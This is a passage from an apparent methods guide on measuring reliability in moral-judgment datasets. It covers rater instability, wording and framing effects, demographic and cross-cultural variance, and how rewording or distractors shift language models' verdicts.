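| Study One, hard 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% | About 45% |
| Study One, hard 2 | 92.1% | 93.9% | About 60% |
| Study One, hard 3 | 59.0% | 89.7% | About 30% |
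| Study Two, easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | Nearly all |
| Study Two, easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | Nearly all |
| Study Two, easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | Nearly all |
| Study Two, hard 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | About 45% |
| Study Two, hard 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | About 40% |
| Study Two, hard 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | About 45% |

Boerstler and colleagues put the instability on controversial pairs at around 10 to 18%. In Study One, four of the six "hard" pairs turned out to be divisive, and on those four people departed from their usual choice 10 to 14% of the time, compared with about 1% or less on the easy pairs.

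The second hard pair in Study Two shows why both columns matter. One patient would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. The other would gain 20 years and could work longer hours, but has no dependents and has waited only three years. Choices split almost evenly, even though most participants had a consistent view. The average participant chose the same patient 86% of the time, but participants differed on which patient. With an even split, the variance of a single choice is about 0.25. The average variance within one person's choices is about 0.10, which is the 40% of the total reported in the table. The rest is lasting disagreement, and none of it comes from differences in strictness, because a choice between two patients has no harsh or lenient answer.

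On the easy pairs, people rarely choose against the majority, and they do so about as often as they depart from their own usual answer. These dissenting choices are probably slips, and a dataset builder would be mistaken to treat them as a minority viewpoint.

Difficulty predicted instability better than anything else the team measured. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, scored both patients with those weights, and used the gap between the scores to measure how close the decision was. On the hard pairs, stability rose with the gap (correlation of 0.43). The number of differing features explained little, since one easy pair differed on all five, as the hard pairs did, and still had 99% stability.

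Haste doesn't explain the changes either. On the evenly split pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Across participants, slower people were only slightly less stable in Study Two (a correlation of −0.16), and Study One found no significant link between speed and stability.

The team also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap may understate how much more people resemble themselves than they resemble others, because each within-person model used only one session, while each between-person model used all of someone's sessions. Even a simulated participant who followed a fixed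 rule perfectly reached only 89% agreement between sessions.

These samples are small and mostly American. People who complete ten sessions and pass the attention checks may also be more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the repeated pairs, and was again higher for difficult pairs and modestly higher for people who took longer.

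### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated whether the agent should go ahead on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). They judged the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed, and 241 of them did so a third time after another week.

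Between the first two waves, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share of participants who switched sides ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Just over half of the sample switched on at least one dilemma, usually only one or two, so a few erratic participants weren't responsible for most of the switching. Some psychologists classify people as utilitarian or not from a single dilemma. On these figures, about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

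Scores averaged over many dilemmas should be more stable. Suppose an analyst wants to measure how strict each rater in the running example is, within one country and using one wording. Ratings of a single act on two occasions would correlate at 0.52 across raters. Averages over 20 acts would correlate at 0.88, because occasion noise largely cancels while each rater's strictness remains. Averaging helps only because some raters are generally stricter than others. If raters differed only in their views of particular acts, averaging would shrink those differences as fast as the noise, and the correlation would not improve. Averaging also would not remove the effect of a bad mood that lasts a whole session.

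This complicates a comparison that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make. They found an average correlation between waves of 0.66 and present it as replicating an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, which also found 0.66. But their figure is the mean of six correlations, each for a single dilemma, while the earlier one is a correlation between people's average scores over five yes-or-no answers. The matching figures therefore don't show that judgments were equally stable in the two studies.

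Labeling requires averaging over raters for each act, rather than over acts for each rater. A stable score for Rater 3's general outlook is weak evidence that Rater 3 will judge the elevator case the same way next week.

### Slips, close calls and changes of mind

A changed answer may be a slip, a sign that the person finds the options nearly equal, or a real change of mind. A slip is an error. Someone who is nearly indifferent may have a stable view that a forced choice can't express. If the person has changed their mind, the earlier answer was accurate when they gave it. A model without terms to distinguish these cases treats all three as occasion noise.

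Slips probably don't explain most of the changes in the kidney data. Inattention should affect easy pairs too, but participants departed from their usual choice on those at most about 1% of the time, compared with 10 to 14% on divisive pairs. In Study Two, participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back and changed it in fewer than 2% of trials.

Near-indifference fits the kidney results better, since people's answers were unstable mainly on pairs that scored close under their own weights. It fits the sacrificial dilemmas less well. Someone who is nearly indifferent should move from about 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale, but the average switch was 3.6 points. Perhaps those people were torn, with strong reasons on each side and a different reason seeming strongest each week. A "no preference" option would identify people who are indifferent but might miss those who are torn.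 Asking people how confident they are may help less than hoped. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), which isn't about morality, annotators' confidence had almost no correlation with how far apart their scores were.

If a person has changed their mind, their new answer should last. Two sessions can't test this, and neither can the stability score, because it ignores order. A person who chose Patient A five times and then Patient B five times gets 50%, the same as a person who alternated. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked with a third wave and concluded that changes generally did not persist. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two waves had about five times the odds of switching again.

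Some of the switches may have been real changes of mind. A rough calculation from the odds ratio and the overall rate of switching suggests that about a third of those who switched answers switched back the next time. If each answer were a random draw from a fixed leaning, half should have switched back, and if every switch were a lasting change of mind, none should have. However, only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind through thought or discussion, and they accounted for 19% of the switches between the first two waves. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking hardly predicted who switched. People's reports of their own reasoning are often inaccurate, so the self-reports are weak evidence about why participants switched.

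Keswani and colleagues also found that about half of their participants made fairly stable choices, and that these people came to rely on fewer features of the patients over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have got tired, which would make them worse. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, and the team argues that they need people's reasons as well.

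Experiments on persuasion suggest a stronger design, because the researcher knows what might have changed people's minds and when. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants judged a set of dilemmas alone, discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Only the last session can show whether an effect lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), conversations with a chatbot shifted how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers, but this particular effect had disappeared two weeks later. The chatbot had been instructed to influence judgments of immorality, not punishment.

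Retesting has its own problems. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes lasting disagreement look larger than it is. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) relays the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's opposite worry that annotators who repeat the same work may become careless or relax their standards. A dataset builder who wants to separate the explanations needs at least three well-spaced sessions and should ask for reasons when an answer changes.

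### What demographics and moral questionnaires explain

Raters' age, gender or politics could explain some of the stable disagreement. They could predict how strict a rater is in general, which would explain part of the rater component. They could also predict which items a rater finds worse, which would explain part of the rater-by-item interaction. Recent annotation studies, mostly of offensive language rather than moral verdicts, find rather little effect on general strictness and somewhat more on which items raters find worse.

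Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed four datasets of harmful language. One of them, POPQUORN, has 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. An earlier analysis had found that ratings differed by age, race and education. When Maurer and colleagues repeated that analysis with a separate baseline for each annotator, every significant demographic effect disappeared.

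The estimated differences barely changed. For Black annotators the coefficient was 0.18 points before and 0.19 after, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16, because the first analysis had treated each rating as if it came from a different person when all the ratings came from only 262 people. That is too few people to establish differences of this size when individuals vary so much, so the result doesn't show that the groups are alike.

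In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues used a method that shrinks weak effects toward zero. In POPQUORN and a corpus of hate speech ratings, no demographic trait kept an effect on its own, but some combinations did. For instance, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. To test whether such patterns were stable, the team randomly split the annotators of a third dataset, D3CODE, into halves that had judged the same items. Only about half of the remaining effects appeared in both halves. One of these was the effect of a moral foundations questionnaire score for how much people care about protecting others from harm.

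In the fourth dataset, the best predictors were annotators' attitudes to the comment they were rating, such as whether they thought it should be removed. Asking about these attitudes is close to asking for the toxicity rating a second time, so the answers predict the rating without explaining much.

Moral questionnaires seem a more promising source for moral data. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) had 57 annotators fill in a moral foundations questionnaire and then judge YouTube comments about six celebrities in public disgrace. The annotators agreed little on how unacceptable the comments were (alpha = 0.22). The team sorted them into two groups by their questionnaire answers, and the smaller group put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. These profiles were not significantly related to gender, age or whether the annotator was a student, an activist or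 a researcher.

Both groups gave the same average rating, 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the questionnaire did not predict strictness. The groups did differ on particular celebrities. Comments about Ellen DeGeneres averaged 2.05 in the first group and 2.27 in the second, while comments about Andrew Tate averaged 1.78 and 1.66. This pattern is consistent with a rater-by-item interaction that a group trait partly explains. However, the differences are small, and the smaller group has 16 people. Lo and colleagues also compared the groups' labels without including a baseline for each annotator, and including one removed the demographic effects in POPQUORN.

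Other studies find group differences that account for little of the variation. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), the strongest demographic link was between political ideology and labeling an election post as speculation. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.27 for this link, or about 7% of the variance in that label. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and political leaning explained a limited part of the variance between annotators.

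*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets account for 92% of the variance in judgments of sexism, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Ethnicity and location still had significant effects, and annotators from Africa had far lower odds of calling a tweet sexist. The paper's odds ratios suggest that the 92% is on the log-odds scale. If so, tweets on which all annotators agreed may have inflated it.

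A group difference can be real and still explain little of the variance in judgments, because people within each group differ so much. Suppose the raters in one country of the running example belong to two equally large groups, and one group is half a point stricter on average. The strictness component of 0.06 is 0.54 in squared points, and the group difference contributes 0.25² = 0.0625 of that. Group membership therefore explains about 12% of the variance in strictness, and under 2% of the variance from strictness, interaction and noise combined. With 500 raters per group judging 50 acts each, the difference would be more than ten standard errors from zero, which is too large to attribute plausibly to chance. A randomly chosen member of the stricter group would still be stricter than a randomly chosen member of the other only about 70% of the time.

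A pattern in group averages may not describe most individuals. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) document claims in experimental psychology that rest on group-level results but fit only a minority of participants, sometimes a tiny one. In their simulations, a set of group effects could emerge even when no participant showed all of them. A builder who wants to predict Rater 3's verdicts will usually learn more from a few dozen of Rater 3's judgments, some of them repeated, than from Rater 3's age, gender and politics.

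## Measuring how much wording changes the verdict

A rater who scores the elevator scene at 6 one week and 8 the next may have slipped or changed their mind. If the second questionnaire described the scene in different words, the wording may have caused the change instead. The crossed core separates the effect of wording from these other causes, because its raters see some scenarios twice in the same wording and others reworded the second time. But researchers use "wording" for several quite different changes, and only one of them is plainly a source of error.

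### Four changes that go by one name

| Change | Elevator example | How to treat a shift in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | "Closed the doors on someone running for them" becomes "pressed the button to close the doors while someone was running for them" | Error |
| Different moral question | "Was it wrong?" becomes "Was he allowed to do it?" | A different measurement, with its own labels |
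| Different frame or point of view | The person left outside tells the story, not the person inside | Error only if raters picture the same facts |
| Edit that changes the moral facts | The person running becomes a colleague on crutches | Signal, because this is a new item |

A paraphrase shouldn't change the verdict, whichever of the four targets the builder has chosen, because the label is supposed to apply to the act, not the sentence. Translations are meant to be paraphrases too, but different people usually rate them.

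Raters may truthfully give different answers if the builder changes the moral question, for example from "how wrong?" to "how forbidden?". The builder should choose the question that fits the label's intended use and treat it as a fixed facet, because an average across the two questions doesn't measure either judgment.

Changes of frame are hard to interpret because they can also change what raters believe happened. When the person left outside tells the elevator story, raters may infer that the person inside saw them coming, which the original leaves open, and judge accordingly. Asking a factual question about both versions, such as "Did he see the person running?", can reveal this. If raters agree on the facts but still judge the two versions differently, the difference is error for anyone who wants a verdict on the act.

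### Asking a different moral question

*Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010), the best-powered comparison of moral terms, found small differences between them. In the study, 740 people in the United States judged 15 short stories about trolley problems, incest, lying, drunk driving and similar matters. Each person used the same term for every story, either "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and for half of them the word "morally" came first. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher scores mean stronger disapproval, "wrong" averaged 5.81, "inappropriate" 5.80, "forbidden" 5.59 and "blameworthy" 5.45. The adjective accounted for about 2% of the variance and "morally" for less than 1%.

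Three of the six groups of stories showed no effect of wording, and the sample was large enough to detect a small one. The differences came mainly from victimless taboo acts, which people rated as less blameworthy (5.60) than wrong (6.17), and from disgusting ways of eating. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different terms.

In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) had 660 people judge three sacrificial dilemmas using seven terms. They describe the differences in judgments between terms as subtle but relevant. Changing whether the act was legal affected judgments under every term, and judgments of impermissibility most.

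In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) argues that people use "permissible," "wrong" and "blame" to make different judgments. People typically ask whether an act is permissible before anyone has done it, and call it wrong afterward. They can also blame someone for an accident, which they would rarely call morally wrong. Experiments that describe a completed act and offer a rating scale may therefore push participants to treat all the terms alike. In one trolley experiment that Malle reviews, 65% of participants said that diverting the train was permissible. Other participants learned what the person had decided, and 49% of them called diverting it morally wrong. If the two groups were alike, at least 14% of people would call the act both permissible and wrong. Some of that overlap could come from the change in timing, since only the second group judged a decision already made.

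Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, attribute the earlier null results to the choice of stories. They wrote stories in which people exercise a right inconsiderately, such as a plane passenger who refuses to switch seats so that newlyweds can sit together. On 100-point scales with a midpoint of 50, participants rated such acts about 36 for goodness and 62 for permissibility on average. A second sample, asked how right the acts were, disapproved less strongly and still rated them permissible. Participants' views about rights predicted their permissibility judgments, while their views about character predicted their wrongness judgments. The same gap didn't appear for sacrificial dilemmas.

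Switching the question may therefore do little harm in a dataset of trolley problems but a good deal in one about everyday rudeness. Closing the elevator doors is like the example of the seat on the plane, in that most people would probably agree he was allowed to do it.

### Order, framing and mood

The order of the stories can change ratings more than the adjective does. In the experiment by O'Hara and colleagues, three trolley stories received an average rating of 3.73 when the mildest came first and 4.90 when it came last. That gap is three times as large as the one between "wrong" and "blameworthy".

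*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an informal review of experiments, collects 16 comparisons of this kind from nine papers. It concludes that order effects are probably real, despite signs that journals favored positive results. The effects are stronger in difficult cases and absent in some others. Earlier stories also seem to make people stricter about later ones, but not more lenient. A dataset builder can shuffle the order for each rater, which spreads the effect across all items instead of concentrating it in a few.

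The review found only one paper that directly tested framing. Researchers described the same trolley choice to some people by who would die and to others by who would be saved. The wording had a large effect on people's judgments in both samples, of 361 and 60 people. But framing effects in other fields have disappeared when researchers described the problem more fully, so some of those participants may have been guessing at details the description left out.

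The review finds the weakest evidence in experiments on mood, in which people judge others after smelling something foul or washing their hands. Several direct replications failed, and the small studies reported suspiciously large effects. The review finds no good evidence that passing disgust changes moral judgments.

### Why a small average can hide large shifts

Most of these experiments test whether one wording produces harsher judgments on average. A dataset builder needs to know something else, which is whether particular items move. Suppose a large survey presents two acts in two paraphrases each:

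| Act | First wording | Second wording | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the extra change | 5.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Closing the elevator doors | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| **Average** | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The average effect of wording is exactly zero. Yet with a cutoff of 5, both labels change, and the two acts trade places. All of the movement belongs to the item-by-wording component, which an analyst can estimate from the spread of the shifts across many items:

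σ²(item-by-wording) = [variance of the shifts − variance due to sampling noise] / 2

We divide by two because each shift is a difference between two wordings, and both contribute to it. In the running example, the wording component is 0.01 and the item-by-wording component is 0.06. Two wordings therefore typically differ by about 0.4 points when averaged over all acts, and the difference for a single act is typically 1.0 points above or below that average.

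In the trolley-and-taboo data, adding "morally" lowered disapproval by an average of 0.19 points across all 15 stories. It made a difference of 0.35 points for disgusting eating in private, but for disgusting eating in public the average rating fell from 5.52 to 4.44, from mild disapproval to mild acceptance. O'Hara and colleagues report that the effects on the taboo and disgust stories never crossed the midpoint of the scale, which is true of the two eating stories averaged together but not of the public one alone.

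Sauter and Schirmer's survey allows a rough estimate of how much such shifts vary, although it tested edits to the facts or their emphasis, not paraphrases. In one dilemma from the dataset behind the survey, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. One edit adds that his death could prevent further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family. Across the survey's 20 dilemmas, the three kinds of edit raised the share of people choosing to break the moral rule by 8, 11 and 12 percentage points.

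The published effect sizes imply that the shifts had standard deviations of about 11, 15 and 16 points across dilemmas. Only about 33 of the 132 participants saw each version of a dilemma, so chance would produce a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. That accounts for all the variation in the first kind of edit. For the emotional and family edits, it leaves true differences between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points, about as large as the average effect. If those differences follow a bell curve, roughly one dilemma in six moves in the opposite direction from the average. These estimates are rough because they rest on 20 dilemmas, but the average alone would not show this variation.

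### What moves a model's verdict

Researchers can test far more rewordings on a model than on people. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then chose one of five verdicts for each version.

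| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed, all models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits: a sentence removed, a trivial detail changed or added | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Persuasion cues, such as saying that friends disapproved | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
| Retelling in a different narrative form | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |

For comparison, three runs on the unchanged post disagreed 8.3% of the time, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface edits as roughly equivalent to noise. That comparison slightly overstates the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict. If a model alternates between two verdicts, a single run will depart only a third to two-thirds as often, or about 3 to 6% of the time here. The surface edits therefore probably changed a few verdicts, and removing a sentence can remove a relevant fact. Either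 way, their effect is small, and the effect of retelling is several times larger.

It's less clear that point of view explains the effect of retelling. The original posts were already in the first person. One of the two retellings kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The other, in the third person, changed 27.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing signs that the post is from a familiar forum, or from changing the question.

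The persuasion cues are partly framing and partly factual, because a narrator's report that everyone disapproved is some evidence about what happened. In one post, a narrator had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Replacing his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong changed the verdicts of three of the four models from blaming nobody to blaming him.

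The team also varied how the models had to answer, using 100 unaltered posts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system message changed 22.5%. Giving the models only the post, without instructions, changed 55% and reduced the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone from 38% to 9%. A post without instructions arguably invites advice rather than a verdict, so the last result isn't simply error. But the location of the instructions has no moral content, so a change caused by it is simply error.

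van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the answer protocol matters more than anything in the story. Their figures don't quite allow that comparison. The 100 posts had equal numbers from four verdict categories, whereas in the full set more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, which was the most stable category. The protocol tests therefore used unusually changeable posts. Classifying free-form advice also adds error, since two people who checked a sample of it agreed on only 66% of the verdicts.

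*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tests additions that shouldn't affect the verdict. Its 60 distractors are short stories and pictures with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood, such as a picnic or a foul smell, placed before the moral question. In dilemmas without a clear right answer, the stories shifted the models' action probabilities, regardless of direction, by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. On 250 Reddit posts, the probability of particular verdicts shifted by up to 28 points, but the direction differed between models. The paper reports both absolute and signed averages because signed averages alone would have hidden much of this movement.

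Comparisons with neutral stories help separate the effect of mood from the effect of adding any story. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the clearly moral option by 30 points compared with no story. Compared with neutral stories, they lowered it by at most 9 points for any model, so at least 20 of Llama's 30 points came from adding a story, whatever its mood. Mood mattered far more when the models judged other people's everyday conduct. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call an act wrong by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 points compared with a neutral one. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of them worse. GPT-4.1 moved less than the three small models, so the size of the effect in stronger systems is an open question.

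The paper acknowledges that what counts as "irrelevant" is itself a judgment. When one story described a messy roommate, a model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood and act accordingly. The paper compares the models to people whose behavior depends on smells and noise, but neither this study nor the Reddit one tested its altered texts on human raters. Because the evidence that disgust affects people's moral judgments is weak, human verdicts might well have changed less than the models' did.

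### Changes of meaning that models miss

A model's verdict can also change too little when new wording changes the meaning of a scenario. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a word or two in each of 30 moral scenarios, sometimes by altering a single letter, so that the meaning changed. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

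| Original and altered scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor / an elderly mosquito | −2.4 / 1.2 | −3.5 / −3.3 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.9 / 0.5 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Setting traps for stray cats / for rats | −2.8 / 1.2 | −4.0 / −1.6 |

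People's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points. The models' ratings moved much less, by 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments. Across the 30 scenarios, ratings of the original and altered versions correlated at 0.54 for people and at 0.80 to 0.99 for the models. The difference from people's correlation was statistically significant for the two GPT models but not for Llama or Centaur. All four models had matched people's averages almost perfectly on the original scenarios, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that they respond less to changes in wording.

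People also miss some changes in wording. They gave a positive rating, 1.8, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, presumably because many of them read "across". The models tested were old or small even in 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is easy to repeat on any model.

More recent models generally respond to such edits. Sauter and Schirmer gave their edited dilemmas to 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, which is close to the human range. The edits themselves may explain part of the contrast with the mosquito test, since an added clause about screaming hostages is harder to overlook than one changed letter.

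Although their average shifts were similar, people and models reacted differently to particular edits and dilemmas. People shifted most in response to the family edits, while most models shifted most in response to the edits about consequences. The consequence edits moved GPT-5.1 by about 5 points, Qwen3-8B by 18 and people by 8, although the models' averages cover many more dilemmas than the human survey. Letting these two models reason before answering made little difference in most cases. In dilemmas that included an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians are at risk, people shifted a lot and the models barely moved. When the question was whether to ban a user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately, but some models reversed their choice completely.

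Across the 20 dilemmas, the rank correlation between a model's shifts and people's ranged from −0.33 to 0.61, depending on the model and the edit. Even a model that reacted exactly like the average person would have a correlation well below 1, because the human shifts contain so much sampling noise.

### Comparing the model with its raters

A builder should estimate the item-by-wording component separately for people and for the model, using the same scenarios and paraphrases. The human estimate comes from the crossed core. The builder should run the model several times on each paraphrase to subtract the variation between runs, just as they subtract occasion noise for people. They should also keep the question and answer format the same, or the comparison will mix the effects of changing those with the effect of wording.

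Suppose two models judge the acts in the running example, with these invented results:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item component | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Item-by-wording component | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Item-by-wording divided by item | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Typical shift of one act between paraphrases | 1.0 points | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |

The ratio matters because some models use the ends of the scale more than people do, as GPT-4o-mini did, and a wider spread can make every component look larger. Flip rates are less useful for this comparison because they depend on how many acts lie near the cutoff as well as on how far each act moves.

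The right human benchmark depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to predict the population verdict should be compared with the average of many raters, as in the table. To find out whether the model's verdicts are as stable across wordings as one person's, the analyst also has to include each rater's individual reactions to particular phrasings. The running example sets these to zero, but real raters surely have some.

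Model B's verdicts change more with wording than its raters' do, so its score on a single wording of the test is partly luck. The builder should average its verdicts over several paraphrases or train it on more than one. Model A's verdicts change less, perhaps because it interprets the acts more accurately than a hurried rater does, or perhaps because it barely uses the details. Edits like the mosquito one can distinguish these explanations. If Model A's verdicts stay the same across paraphrases but change when a new fact changes people's verdicts, its steadiness is an advantage.

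A model that gives the same score for both wordings may still be marked wrong. Suppose Model A scores closing the elevator doors at 5.1 in both wordings from the earlier table. The raters averaged 4.5 in the first wording and 5.5 in the second, so their overall average is 5.0 and the label should be "wrong". If a dataset contains only the first wording, its label will be "not wrong" and the model's answer will count as a mistake.

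## Measuring differences between cultures

A dataset that covers several countries usually needs translations, so the wording changes along with the raters. Before separating the effect of wording from the effect of raters, the dataset's builder has to decide which kind of difference between countries matters. People in one country may judge everything more harshly than people elsewhere, which is the country component of the full model. They may also judge particular acts more harshly, which is the country-by-item component.

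### Stricter everywhere, or stricter about some things

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether nine behaviors were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, list the percentages answering "unacceptable". Four of the countries illustrate both kinds of difference:

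| Country | Gambling | Abortion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 35% | 20% | +15 |
| Israel | 55% | 40% | +15 |
| United States | 29% | 47% | −18 |
| Italy | 71% | 28% | +43 |

Israelis are 20 percentage points more likely than the British to object to each of the two behaviors, so the gap between the behaviors is the same in both countries. Americans and Italians are about equally strict, with an average of 36% objecting across the nine behaviors in each country, but they rank gambling and abortion in opposite orders.

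The model shows why strictness can't reverse the order. A country's average rating of an act is the sum of the overall mean, the item effect, the country effect and the country-by-item effect. Subtracting the rating of act B from that of act A leaves:

gap in one country = (item A − item B) + (country-by-item A − country-by-item B)

The country effect cancels out, but it can still change a label. Most Israelis object to gambling and most British people don't, so a label based on the majority view would depend on which country the annotators came from.

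In the running example, the country component is 0.02 and the country-by-item component is 0.05. The gap between two acts therefore varies from country to country with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05) × 3, or 0.95 points. If two acts are one point apart on average across countries, about 15% of countries will put them in the opposite order, compared with only about 2% if they are two points apart. Any two countries will disagree about which of two randomly picked acts is worse roughly 15% of the time, however much the countries differ in strictness.

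We can split Pew's national percentages as we split the three-person panel's scores, with countries in place of raters. In the 24 countries with complete data, behaviors account for about 50% of the variance, country strictness for 32% and the country-by-behavior interaction for 18%. On these topics, countries differ more in strictness than in how they rank the behaviors, which is the opposite of the running example. Even so, more people object to abortion than to gambling in eight of the 25 countries, and fewer do in the other 17. The variance shares are calculated from national percentages, so they leave out all disagreement among people in the same country.

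### How much of the variation lies between countries

The intraclass correlation includes that disagreement. For a single survey question, it is:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

A value of 0.31 means that 31% of the variation in answers lies between countries. It also means that the answers of two people from the same country correlate at 0.31.

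Palikot, Haas and Kryś calculated this figure for 243 questions in the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Their paper, *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, appeared in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* in December 2025. A panel of judges sorted the questions into domains, and the table gives the results for some of these domains.

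| Domain | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Under the survey's own classification, economic values, the qualities people want in children, and membership of organizations also average below 10%. The economy's place in the list therefore depends partly on whose classification of the questions is used.

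Most of the variance lies within countries, even on questions about sexuality. If two countries differ by a typical amount on a question with an intraclass correlation of 0.31, a random person from the more disapproving country will disapprove more than a random person from the other country about 75% of the time. With an intraclass correlation of 0.09, this happens about 62% of the time.

An intraclass correlation for one question cannot separate strictness from ranking, which takes several questions. It also includes people's inconsistency in the variation within countries. For a single act in the running example, 0.07 of the 0.53 variance among raters (13%) lies between countries. Without occasion noise, the share would be 23%. A low intraclass correlation can therefore mean that people within a country disagree, or that each person's answer changes from one occasion to the next.

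These percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for a moral dataset. The survey measures general attitudes, such as how important religion is to a person. A verdict on a scenario also depends on details that general questions leave out, such as who was harmed and whether they agreed to it. Two people who differ sharply about religion may still agree that it is wrong to take cash from a lost wallet.

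### Evidence from particular acts

The broadest evidence on concrete items comes from ratings of how appropriate behavior is, which is close to but not the same as how wrong it is. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate 150 combinations of 15 behaviors and 10 situations, such as laughing out loud in a library. Societies ranked the combinations similarly, but those that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall. The model's estimates imply a difference of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale between Ethiopia and Sweden, which scored lowest and highest on prioritizing care and liberty. Relative to their general permissiveness, societies with these priorities were also more tolerant of vulgar behavior and less tolerant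 of inconsiderate behavior. A generally lenient society might therefore judge an inconsiderate act, such as closing the elevator doors on someone, quite harshly.

Sacrificial dilemmas give a similar picture with far fewer items. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analyzed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, 72% would divert it if the one person's body is what stops it, and 51% would push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Support for the three actions ranked in the same order in every country. The gap between the last two versions varied by country, even among countries with large samples, so there is some country-by-item variance. The gap between the first two also seemed to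 vary, but mostly in countries with few participants, which suggests sampling error.

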